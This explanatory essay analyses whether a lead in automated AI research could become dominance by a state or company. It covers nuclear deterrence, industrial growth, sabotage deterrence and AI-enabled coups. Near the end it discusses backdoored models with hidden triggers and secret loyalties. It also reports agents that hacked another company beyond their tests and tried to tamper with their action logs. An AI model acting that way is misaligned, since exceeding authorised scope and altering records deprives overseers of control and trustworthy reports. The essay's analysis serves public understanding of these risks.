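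### If progress reaches a ceiling

When the leader runs out of ways to improve its software, the follower can catch up. Suppose that software on the 17-month path can become at most 512 times as good as it was at the start. The leader reaches this limit in month 17, when its software is 30 times as good as the follower's, and stops improving. The follower, 4.5 months behind, keeps accelerating along the same path. The leader's advantage falls to 11-fold after two months and twofold after four, and disappears after 4.5 months.

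In this example, the leader's software is at least ten times as good as the follower's for only about three and a half months. If the ceiling were lower, so that software could become only 64 times as good, the leader would never be more than about eight times ahead. Acceleration produces a large gap that may not last, so the gap's importance depends on how much the leader can do before it closes.

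A lead of a few months could be enough for work done entirely on computers. With 10 to 30 times as many AI researchers as its closest rival, a company might search most of the world's important software for flaws before anyone else could. It could then exploit the flaws or repair them. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a leader that shared its repairs would make others safer.

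Three and a half months is very little time to build factories, power stations or large numbers of a new kind of weapon. A leader that needed these things would have to begin before the software peak or slow the follower down. It might also use the months to obtain more chips, which would raise its ceiling and keep it ahead even after both had the same software.

A follower that is too slow may not benefit from the ceiling in time. If it improves half as fast as the leader did, it reaches the ceiling about 22 months after the leader, rather than 4.5 months.

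## Whether a research lead becomes dominance between states

On the 17-month path, the leader finished with AI software 30 times as good as its closest follower's. If the two are states, the leader may be unable to coerce the follower despite this research lead, because the follower still has its army, its factories and perhaps nuclear weapons.

A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible, would overcome all of this. A state could have such an advantage and never use it.

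States lead their rivals much more often than they dominate them. The United States spends more on its armed forces than any other country, yet it can't make Russia or China obey, because either could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Even without dominance, a lead might let a state win a regional war, read its rivals' secrets or get better terms in trade.

Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, gives a military test. A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Tom Davidson of Forethought considers an economic route to dominance, in which one country comes to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone.

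### From discovery to usable force

A discovery adds nothing to a state's military strength until people turn it into something soldiers can use. Engineers have to design, test and mass-produce a weapon. Soldiers then have to train with it, and commanders need a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with it.

AI could shorten design the most, because design is mainly thinking. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales take 21 to 22 percent, and making and launching the rockets takes the remaining 31 to 51 percent.

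If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two to three. Pimpale thinks the cost of military hardware could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s. AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching rockets by two thirds to four fifths for that to happen. He expects large savings there too, because the price of many components is mostly the cost of designing and certifying them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

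Simulation can replace some tests, but engineers still have to fly a new missile to find out whether it works, and rivals can often watch. Production takes longer. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a power plant or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, and Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which was unusually fast, took ten months. A brief lead in software could end before such a factory opened.

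Small weapons might get around this. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and suggest that a state could build such a force quickly and secretly. But fitting in a hangar doesn't mean the drones could be built quickly. The calculation allows for ten billion drones, which would take several years to make at the rate the world makes smartphones, somewhat more than one billion a year.

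AI could nearly eliminate training for weapons that fly or steer themselves, since every copy of the software has the same skills. Doctrine is harder to speed up because it depends on how an enemy reacts. In 1940 France and Britain had at least as many tanks as Germany, but German commanders concentrated theirs, linked them by radio and coordinated them with aircraft. AI could run millions of simulated battles to look for tactics like these, but officers would still have to trust the results enough to reorganise an army around them.

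### Cyber operations

Cyber operations avoid most of these delays. Once attackers have a program that exploits a software flaw, they can copy it for free and use it anywhere within seconds. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as one area where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

Cyberattacks have achieved much less than that so far. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research institute RAND, notes that states have almost always used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes, although people have long described them as strategic. Sulmeyer's reasons are that attackers can't predict an operation's effects with confidence, have to work within complex secrecy rules, and have too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale.

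The war in Ukraine fits this account. Many experts expected a sweeping cyber offensive to be decisive in Russia's 2022 invasion, but cyberattacks played a relatively modest role, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, so it is hard to coordinate with an army's movements.

Sulmeyer expects AI to make cyber operations significantly more useful for strategic purposes, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. If an attack takes 5,000 hours of expert work, a team of ten people would need about three months. A thousand AI researchers could do it in five hours, if the work could be divided that finely.

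More labour does less to make an attack's effects predictable, and an attacker seeking domination would need predictability most. A state that wants to black out a city can try again if the first attempt fails, but a failed attempt to disable a rival's nuclear forces could bring nuclear retaliation. The defender may also repair the flaw that the attack relies on before the attacker uses it.

Cyber skills are spreading as well, so an American lead may be brief. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China already has models with remarkable cyber abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

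In the long run, AI may help defenders more than attackers. Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, a news release from the US National Academies, expects more danger in the near term but better security later, if governments and companies invest and coordinate. In the meantime, a state that searched the world's important software for flaws months before anyone else did could do great damage, such as stealing secrets on a huge scale and shutting down power grids. Its victims would still have any weapons that it couldn't reach through a network.

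### Nuclear deterrence

The military route therefore depends on whether AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear arsenal. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani calls the secure second strike, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. As long as a rival can do unacceptable damage in return, attacking it first would be suicidal, however good the attacker's AI. Lalwani says a "splendid first strike", which destroys a whole arsenal, would require finding every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers.

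Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to achieve at the same time. He argues that cost has made them impractical, and that none is physically impossible.

| What the attacker must do | What AI-assisted research might provide | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a launch on warning | Missiles that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes; cyberattacks that confuse warning systems | The rival can raise its alert level in a crisis |
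| Find and sink submarines | Radar and laser satellites; underwater drones that follow each submarine | Radar reveals wakes only in some conditions; lasers need clear weather |
| Find mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Launchers move and can hide among decoys |
| Destroy missile silos | More accurate missiles | Silos can launch faster than other platforms |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | The rival can build more missiles |
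| Overcome the taboo on nuclear weapons | Small, precise warheads that might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions | Leaders may still refuse |

The attacker needs all six to work nearly perfectly. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If the chance of sinking each submarine rises to 99 percent, the probability of sinking all ten rises to about 90 percent. One survivor could be enough to deter the attack, since a single submarine can carry many warheads.

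Missile defence could stop a few surviving missiles, but it would probably cost more than Pimpale suggests. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends more than the attacker. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. If the rival's own AI made missiles cheaper too, adding missiles would again cost less than intercepting them. Interceptors in orbit also keep moving, so most would be over the wrong part of the Earth when the missiles were launched.

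An attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation. Tens of thousands of interceptors, satellites and underwater drones would have to work together for the first time on the day of the war. More AI researchers could improve the simulations, but they would still rest on guesses about secret equipment and how the rival's officers would behave.

The rival would also see much of the preparation. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028 and is already pursuing space-based missile defence. If China or Russia feared for its arsenal, it could build more launchers or keep more of them ready to fire. Pimpale expects such fears to raise the risk of war before anyone finishes the projects.

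A lead of a few months in AI software is very unlikely to let a state overcome nuclear deterrence. A ten-year lead might, if it also brought the state far more industry, so military dominance would depend on economic dominance.

### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion would need robots that can build more factories and more robots. Machines have never multiplied this way because each one needed people to run it. If robots could do that work, a shortage of workers would no longer stop machines from multiplying.

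MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy example to illustrate how fast automated industry could grow. In it, automated factories could double in number in two years if all of them built new factories, but only three quarters do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every 2.5 years.

A country's industrial growth depends heavily on how much it reinvests. Over 20 years, a country that devotes three quarters of its factories to expansion would end up with about 270 times as many as it started with, compared with only nine times as many if it devotes a quarter. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that an industrial explosion could favour authoritarian states, which may find it easier to hold down consumption and ignore environmental rules.

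Growth could be faster if construction time did not limit it. A robot that costs $100,000 and works almost around the clock might do the work of five people earning $50,000 each. After $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, it would pay for itself in less than six months. But that return would fall as more robots competed for the same jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

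### Davidson's two arguments

Davidson suggested in August 2025 that the country leading in AI might produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. He argues first that growth could keep accelerating, because a richer economy could build more AI and robots, which would make it richer still. If the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, the larger country grows faster.

He uses the equation

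*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. Suppose that one country starts at 2 and the other at 1. When the larger has grown 100-fold, the smaller has not quite doubled, and the larger produces 99 percent of their combined output. Under ordinary exponential growth at the same rate, it would have stayed at two thirds.

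Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so if the United States had 25 percent of world output, the countries producing the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable gain would take the United States from 25 to about 70 percent. Together with its allies, the United States already has more than half.

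No country makes everything it needs, however. Chipmaking, for example, relies on specialised machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He considers this a minor loss if the economy doubles within weeks. But if it doubles every 2.5 years, recovery would take about four years, and few governments would survive that. A gradual separation from foreign suppliers seems more plausible.

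Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. Excluding other democracies from the technology would offend many of its own citizens. He thinks the effort is most likely to come from an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might also attempt it.

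Members of such a bloc might also hesitate for fear of being cut off later themselves. If 51 people out of 100 can cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc united by ideology. It would not apply to a single country whose government could prevent part of the country from breaking away.

His second argument concerns unclaimed resources, mainly in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all others combined. It is unclear why other countries would allow this. A country with 60 percent of the world's output might claim only 60 percent of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids states from claiming territory in space, though a dominant state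 might ignore it.

Space matters more to the argument as a way to keep a lead. Technology may eventually reach its limits, and laggards could then catch up. But if the leader had already taken most of the solar system's resources, the others would still be weaker even with the same technology.

Davidson also considers it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company's $1 trillion of factories and robots doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If they doubled every 2.5 years, the same growth would take more than 22 years, and governments would have ample time to intervene.

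### How long it would take

Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output. To reach 99 percent, its output has to go from one third of everyone else's to 99 times as much, a 297-fold rise in the ratio. If its output grows by a factor *g* each year and the rest of the world's by a factor *h*, this takes ln 297 / ln(*g*/*h*) years.

| Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
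|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years | Grows 3% a year | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Doubles every year | Grows 3% a year | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubles every 5 years | 8 | 24 | 41 |

These times start when automated production already makes up most of the leader's economy, so the whole process would take longer. The first two rows also assume that nobody else copies the technology for many years. If the rest of the world began to grow as fast as the leader after five years, a leader whose output doubled every 2.5 years would stop at 53 percent of world output, and one whose output doubled every year would stop at 90 percent. Imitation after five years could therefore prevent near-total dominance at the slower speed but come too late at the faster one.

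Raw materials would also become a problem. In the 23-year case, the leader's economy grows almost 600-fold. If its energy use rose in proportion from a quarter of today's world total, it would need about 150 times as much energy as the whole world now uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar power for even a hundredfold increase in energy would take 20 billion tons of copper, about three times all known and estimated deposits. But they say that ordinary rock contains thousands of times as much copper at low concentrations, and that engineers may find substitutes. Mining that rock or finding substitutes quickly would not be easy, though a richer economy may also need less energy and metal per dollar of output.

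Economic dominance would not give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage while others had nuclear weapons. North Korea produces a tiny fraction of world output, yet its arsenal makes an attack on it very dangerous. To dominate such states, the leader would have to use its factories to build the satellites, interceptors and submarine hunters described above. It might be able to afford them if it had hundreds of times today's industry, but its rivals would have had years to see this coming.

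### The nuclear monopoly and the spread of technology

The United States was the only country with a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin. The United States and its allies flew in supplies for almost a year.

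The monopoly brought so little control partly because the United States had few bombs, only about a dozen in mid-1947. Slow bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet defences, and a large Soviet army threatened Western Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war, although some people urged an attack before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Soviet spies had obtained the American design, which helped Soviet scientists end the monopoly sooner.

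An AI leader might have a larger advantage than the United States had with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, because AI that improved production as well as design could let it build weapons in quantity before anyone copied them. But if imitation sped up tenfold, a four-year monopoly would shrink to about five months. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the comparison between superintelligence and the bomb. One difference is that a bomb has a single use, whereas better AI could help with every stage of building military power. The American monopoly is therefore good evidence that a monopoly on an invention is not enough for domination, but weaker evidence about a monopoly on fast invention and fast production together.

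The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion about economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rose during past industrial revolutions more by spreading broadly useful technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them or leading the newest industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because American firms in many industries adopted machine tools and had enough mechanical engineers to use them well. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, while the United States spread computing more widely and stayed ahead.

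If AI follows this pattern, a country with the best models could fall behind one that uses slightly worse models in more factories, hospitals and offices. Using AI that widely requires people who know how to fit it into existing work, and Ding's cases suggest that training them takes decades. AI might break the pattern if it could do their work itself, such as redesigning a factory and teaching the staff, because adoption would no longer have to wait for universities to produce experts. Owners would still have to replace old equipment, and workers and regulators might resist, but Ding's argument is strongest for the years before AI can do most skilled work.

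### Threats, sabotage and pre-emption

Rivals could try to stop the leader before its project succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Its premise is that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to gain complete power. States would threaten to disable any such project. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

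MAIM is meant mainly to deter what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such projects are easy targets because frontier AI needs huge, hot data centres that are difficult to put underground, chips from a fragile supply chain, and companies whose security is often lax. They also answer several published criticisms.

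Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one state could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. They and David Abecassis also questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. This intelligence work is a good reason to expect governments to prepare, but a weaker reason to expect them to decide correctly, because the most important models may exist only inside a company and an agency could misjudge how good they are.

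Abecassis warned that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. The 17-month path falls within that range, but its pace only slightly more than doubles in the first ten months. A rival that waits for clear signs of acceleration might have about half a year left to respond.

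Iskander Rehman and colleagues raised a more basic problem, which is that a threatened state loses its project whether it stops or the rival carries out the threat. It might therefore continue and hope that the sabotage fails. For the threat to deter the state, continuing has to leave it worse off than stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on protection, and that rivals could escalate further. They also suggest tying the threats to the riskiest methods, so that a state could keep developing AI in slower ways.

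Further escalation makes the threat more effective but also more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM threatens military escalation, and that if developers made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race for superintelligence causes most of this danger with or without MAIM. They recommend clear communication, inspections and restraint in protecting projects against sabotage. Such restraint could make models easier for criminals to steal, because much of the security that would keep out a foreign saboteur also prevents theft.

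Leaders might have to make these decisions unusually fast. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks", as MacAskill and Moorhouse recall. A government that discovered a rival's automated research late could face similar pressure. It would also have worse information about what it was trying to stop, because photographs from above can reveal a missile site but not whether a data centre is serving customers or designing the next model.

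Sabotage also works only for a limited time. Pimpale warns that once the gap is large, the leader will already have trained highly capable systems, and destroying a data centre will not remove them. States with weak AI programmes have the most reason to act early, because they are least able to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

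## Whether a research lead becomes power inside a state or company

Nuclear weapons protect states from each other, but not citizens from their own government or a company based in their country. Someone trying to take control at home faces no rival arsenal, but needs the people who run the army, the civil service and the largest companies to cooperate or at least stay out of the way.

### Why leaders need cooperation

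MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, draw on *The Logic of Political Survival* (2005), a political science book that argues that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters. These supporters administer the state and put down uprisings, and they can abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints them.

People can also resist without rebelling. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Selcuk Gultasli, in the interview *Tom Davidson*, that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Officials given a legally doubtful order, such as one to begin mass surveillance, would probably question it and carry it out slowly.

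Such refusals have stopped attempts to take power. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A coup does not need the active support of a whole army. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. But they still depended on those forces standing aside, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

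Executives depend on their staff in a similar way. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff's power protected Altman from the board that was supposed to supervise him, so it does not always check a chief executive.

The number of people a plot needs greatly affects its chance of holding together. Suppose a plot fails if any participant refuses or exposes it, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so. A plot with 100 participants then has a 0.6 percent chance of holding together. With ten participants the chance is 60 percent, and with three it is 86 percent. Real people influence each other, so one refusal may lead to many, or fear may keep everyone quiet, but a plotter who needs fewer people still has fewer chances of being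 betrayed.

### When AI does their jobs

Davidson points out that developers could design AI to obey every order without question. One person could then command an enormous AI workforce.

Until now, large projects have needed many people. Hadshar cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders of such projects usually have to convince their staff that the work is acceptable. This check on leaders can fail even without AI, since most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

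Ordinary citizens could lose influence too. Hadshar argues that governments have a financial reason to look after their people, because healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work, a strike would do the government little harm.

Obedient AI could also make a regime last longer. Human supporters change their minds, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a loyal model and keep replacing its AI staff with fresh copies. The model could go on serving a dictator's aims after the dictator died.

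Automation does not necessarily weaken the power to refuse orders. Today's commercial models refuse many requests, and a government could buy systems that refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. The effect depends on whose instructions the AI follows and who can change them.

### The argument for AI-enabled coups

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They identify three main risk factors.

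The most direct route to power inside a state or company is AI that is openly loyal to one person. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey that leader instead of the law. Everyone could see who commanded the systems, but by the time the leader gave an unlawful order, the chain of command might no longer include anyone able to refuse it.

AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve its users while working for someone else. If it helped build later models, it might pass the loyalty on to them. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers built models that seemed helpful and honest until a hidden trigger set off different behaviour. Standard safety training could leave that behaviour in place.

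The experiment suggests that secret loyalties may be possible, but it falls far short of demonstrating one, because responding to a trigger is much simpler than serving someone's interests across many situations and judging when to stay hidden.

Exclusive access is the remaining risk factor. A few people with sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design could build up their power before others understood what was happening.

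The risk factors matter differently for different actors, because each starts with part of what a takeover would require.

| Actor | What the actor already has | What AI might add | What the actor would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Lawful command of the army, police and civil service | Staff who do not refuse | Automated forces loyal to one person, and courts and a legislature that fail to stop their use |
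| Leader of an AI company | Models, compute and technical staff | Exclusive capabilities, or secret loyalties in systems that others buy | A state that depends on those systems and does not detect the loyalties |
| General or senior official | Authority over part of the state | Influence over automated systems outside that part | Access to those systems, and no effective resistance from other officials and forces |

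80,000 Hours adds that a hostile foreign government might gain control of another country's military AI. Even a successful takeover would leave many other centres of power in place. Hadshar notes that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

### What automated research adds

Obedient AI workers could weaken people's power to refuse even if science continued at its present speed. But if everyone could buy similar AI, courts, newspapers and opposition parties would have it too. They could also see a government replacing its officials and object before it had finished.

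Automated research could remove both of these protections by giving a few people new capabilities that nobody else knew about. Davidson considers improvements to AI software the most politically destabilising kind of AI progress because, unlike new data centres, they leave nothing for outsiders to see. He worries that a few hundred or a few thousand people could control an enormously powerful technology while most of society did not know about it.

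Faster progress would add to the problem because laws take years to write. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later. If AI progress became ten times as fast, 39 months would bring more than 30 years' worth of advances at the old pace. A company board that met every three months would have two and a half years' worth of advances to consider at each meeting.

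Davidson compares this with Facebook, which developed over one or two decades while the public argued about its effects. Many people think governments still responded too late. Davidson says political institutions have no serious strategy for an intelligence explosion, which he judges about 50 percent likely within five years. The evidence on whether AI research can sustain such an acceleration is mixed.

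Institutions can act much faster in a recognised emergency than when drafting a complicated law. A judge can block an order within hours, and a legislature can vote overnight. But they must first know that something is wrong, so secrecy may weaken these checks more than speed does.

### A company with a one-year research lead

Suppose a company is a year ahead of every rival in AI research but has no armed force. If AI software doubles in quality every 4.5 months, the company's software is about six times as good as its closest rival's. If instead each doubling is faster than the last, as on the 17-month path, the company's software would be about 220 times as good at the end of that path.

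The company could earn a great deal, find flaws in other people's software and get better advice than any government minister. But it would have no police, no soldiers and no legal right to give orders to the public. Its data centres would need permission to operate from the state where they were located. If that state's government felt threatened, it could regulate the company, arrest its executives or seize its machines.

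This is a strong objection to the idea that a research lead brings political power, especially if the lead is closer to six times than 220 times. The objection depends on the government knowing about the lead, understanding it and being willing to act.

Hadshar imagines a case in which the government is no longer willing to restrain a leading AI company. A company called Apex automates AI research in 2029, and the US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Later the president wants to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but gives up when the council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse and let China overtake the US.

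Apex never needs a coup in this story because officials rely on its systems to predict what would happen if they opposed it. This outcome depends on the questionable assumptions that the government buys its most important systems from one supplier and that independent economists and other companies' models miss the bias. In Hadshar's story, competitors start their own intelligence explosions within months of Apex, which should make it easier to get a second opinion.

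Government seizure of the company might not solve the problem either. Hadshar warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to take power but easier for officials. If a president took over the leading company, he or she would have both the research lead and lawful command of the armed forces.

Hadshar also considers a lead so large that the company could quickly build a secret army or persuade others to hand over power, which she describes as even more like science fiction. Only the army would require factories. With a one-year lead, the company seems much more likely to gain influence over a government than to replace it.

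### Turning wealth into rule

The company might instead become rich enough to get its way. Today, wealth does not directly give its owner the power to rule. Hadshar notes that the three richest men in the world are together worth more than $1 trillion, but none of them can command an army or cancel an election. A rich company also depends on the state to protect its property and enforce its contracts.

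Hadshar replies that the relationship could change if AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue. The government would then have a financial reason to serve the companies and much less reason to serve voters. Elections might continue, but lobbying and misinformation could distort them, and technology might change too quickly for a vote every few years to have much effect.

Oil-rich states are a rough comparison. Some political scientists argue that rulers who live on oil revenue are less accountable because they do not need to tax their citizens much. But Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil in 1969, and it remained a democracy. If AI revenue has similar effects, it would be most dangerous where institutions were already weak.

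A company could also use AI to lobby far more intensively. Hadshar imagines a company using AI to study each member of Congress and offering whatever is most likely to win that person over, including superhuman help with re-election. She says it is unclear how well this would work, since people may already resist manipulation fairly well and AI may not become much better at manipulating them than human lobbyists are.

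### A head of government with ordinary AI

A head of government who uses the same AI as everyone else has no research lead, but already has the legal authority that a company lacks. Such a leader needs people to keep obeying after the orders become unlawful.

This can be difficult, as South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, found when he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon had declared it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

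AI that works only through a computer could not have cleared the chamber for him, but armed robots that obeyed him personally might have, and they would not have hesitated. A leader's chance of succeeding in a sudden takeover therefore depends most on how far AI has replaced soldiers and police.

A slower takeover might need less force. 80,000 Hours suggests that leaders could use AI to improve surveillance and law enforcement and then turn both against their opponents. Much of surveillance is reading and sorting information, which ordinary AI can already do. A leader who once needed thousands of analysts to watch the opposition might need only a few people and a large amount of compute.

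Replacing officials could also look like routine cost-cutting. Davidson sees an early version of this in DOGE, Elon Musk's project to make the US government more efficient. Governments will have strong incentives to use AI wherever it is cheaper than people, and each replacement may be lawful and sensible by itself. The danger comes if a leader later gives an unlawful order and the officials who would have refused it have been replaced.

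A head of government has a more direct route to domestic control than a company with a research lead does. The leader needs only AI good enough to replace the people who might refuse orders, not a secret breakthrough. Automated research would bring such AI sooner, and a lead over everyone else would make it harder for courts and opponents to check what the government's systems were doing.

### How slowly institutions adopt AI

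Replacing soldiers and officials takes much longer than building a model that could do their work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technologies slowly.

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separates this process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses them is an innovation. Diffusion begins when a few people try the product and continues as they change how they work. Testing a model shows little about whether a product built on it will be useful. An army would have to go through all these stages before it could rely on robots instead of soldiers, and until then soldiers could refuse unlawful orders.

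A past forecast gives this view some support. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses a 2021 essay about the following five years by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo predicted the technology remarkably well, but his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later acknowledged. Someone who correctly forecasts an intelligence explosion could be similarly wrong about its political consequences. Predictions that those consequences will come slowly call for caution for the same reason.

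One reply is that some uses of AI do not depend on widespread adoption. A frontier developer can use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or ministries to reorganise. Hacking and targeted persuasion affect people who have never chosen to use the system. Slow adoption therefore offers more protection against an automated army than against a company with secret capabilities.

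Competition could also make institutions less cautious. Hadshar thinks militaries will probably want strong safeguards before they trust autonomous weapons, but that a conflict between great powers might lead them to rush deployment. Legislatures would have several chances to set rules if adoption still took ten years, but if a war cut that to one or two years, they might have to choose between safeguards and keeping up with an enemy.

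### Staff who leak or refuse

Until AI replaces them, employees of AI companies and governments can expose a plot or refuse to take part. Thousands of Google employees used this power in 2018 to protest against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other companies took over the work.

Automation could weaken this protection without anyone intending it to. A company that can run an AI researcher for less than an engineer's salary will want fewer engineers, and a competitor that keeps its human staff may fall behind. Today, a secret change to an important model would have to get past many people who understand how the model works. If AI did most of the development and checking, a few executives might be the only people who could notice such a change.

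The number of human researchers may not fall right away. While AI still needs direction, it makes each researcher more productive, so a company may hire more of them. The company could also use some of its AI researchers to look for hidden loyalties and report suspicious changes. But those reports would be useful only if they reached someone who did not answer to the people plotting to take power.

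Many people outside these organisations would also want to stop a takeover. Hadshar argues that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most powerful people, who might lose out to a rival. She sees this as a serious reason why power might stay spread out, but worries that people could fail to act because they did not understand what was happening, particularly if they got their information from AI advisers that favoured the company behind them.

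The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about whether deliberate power grabs, economic change or damage to public understanding is the most important danger. She accepts that AI research may not accelerate much and that existing regulation may be enough. She considers extreme concentration of power "far from guaranteed" but still likely enough to be very concerning.

### Whether AI obeys its owner

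So far, both the company and the head of government have gained power because their AI systems did what their owners wanted. But the systems might have other aims, and then the owner could lose control of the power they provide.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents went beyond their cybersecurity tests and hacked another company. Chan and colleagues add that the agents tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

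The incident shows that an owner can give AI systems a limited task and have them do something quite different. It does not show that the agents wanted political power, and taking over a government would be far harder than hacking one company. Chan and colleagues also report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. They warn that systems with the wrong aims could pass those aims on to the models they help to build, and that people who no longer do AI research themselves may lose the skills to find the problem.

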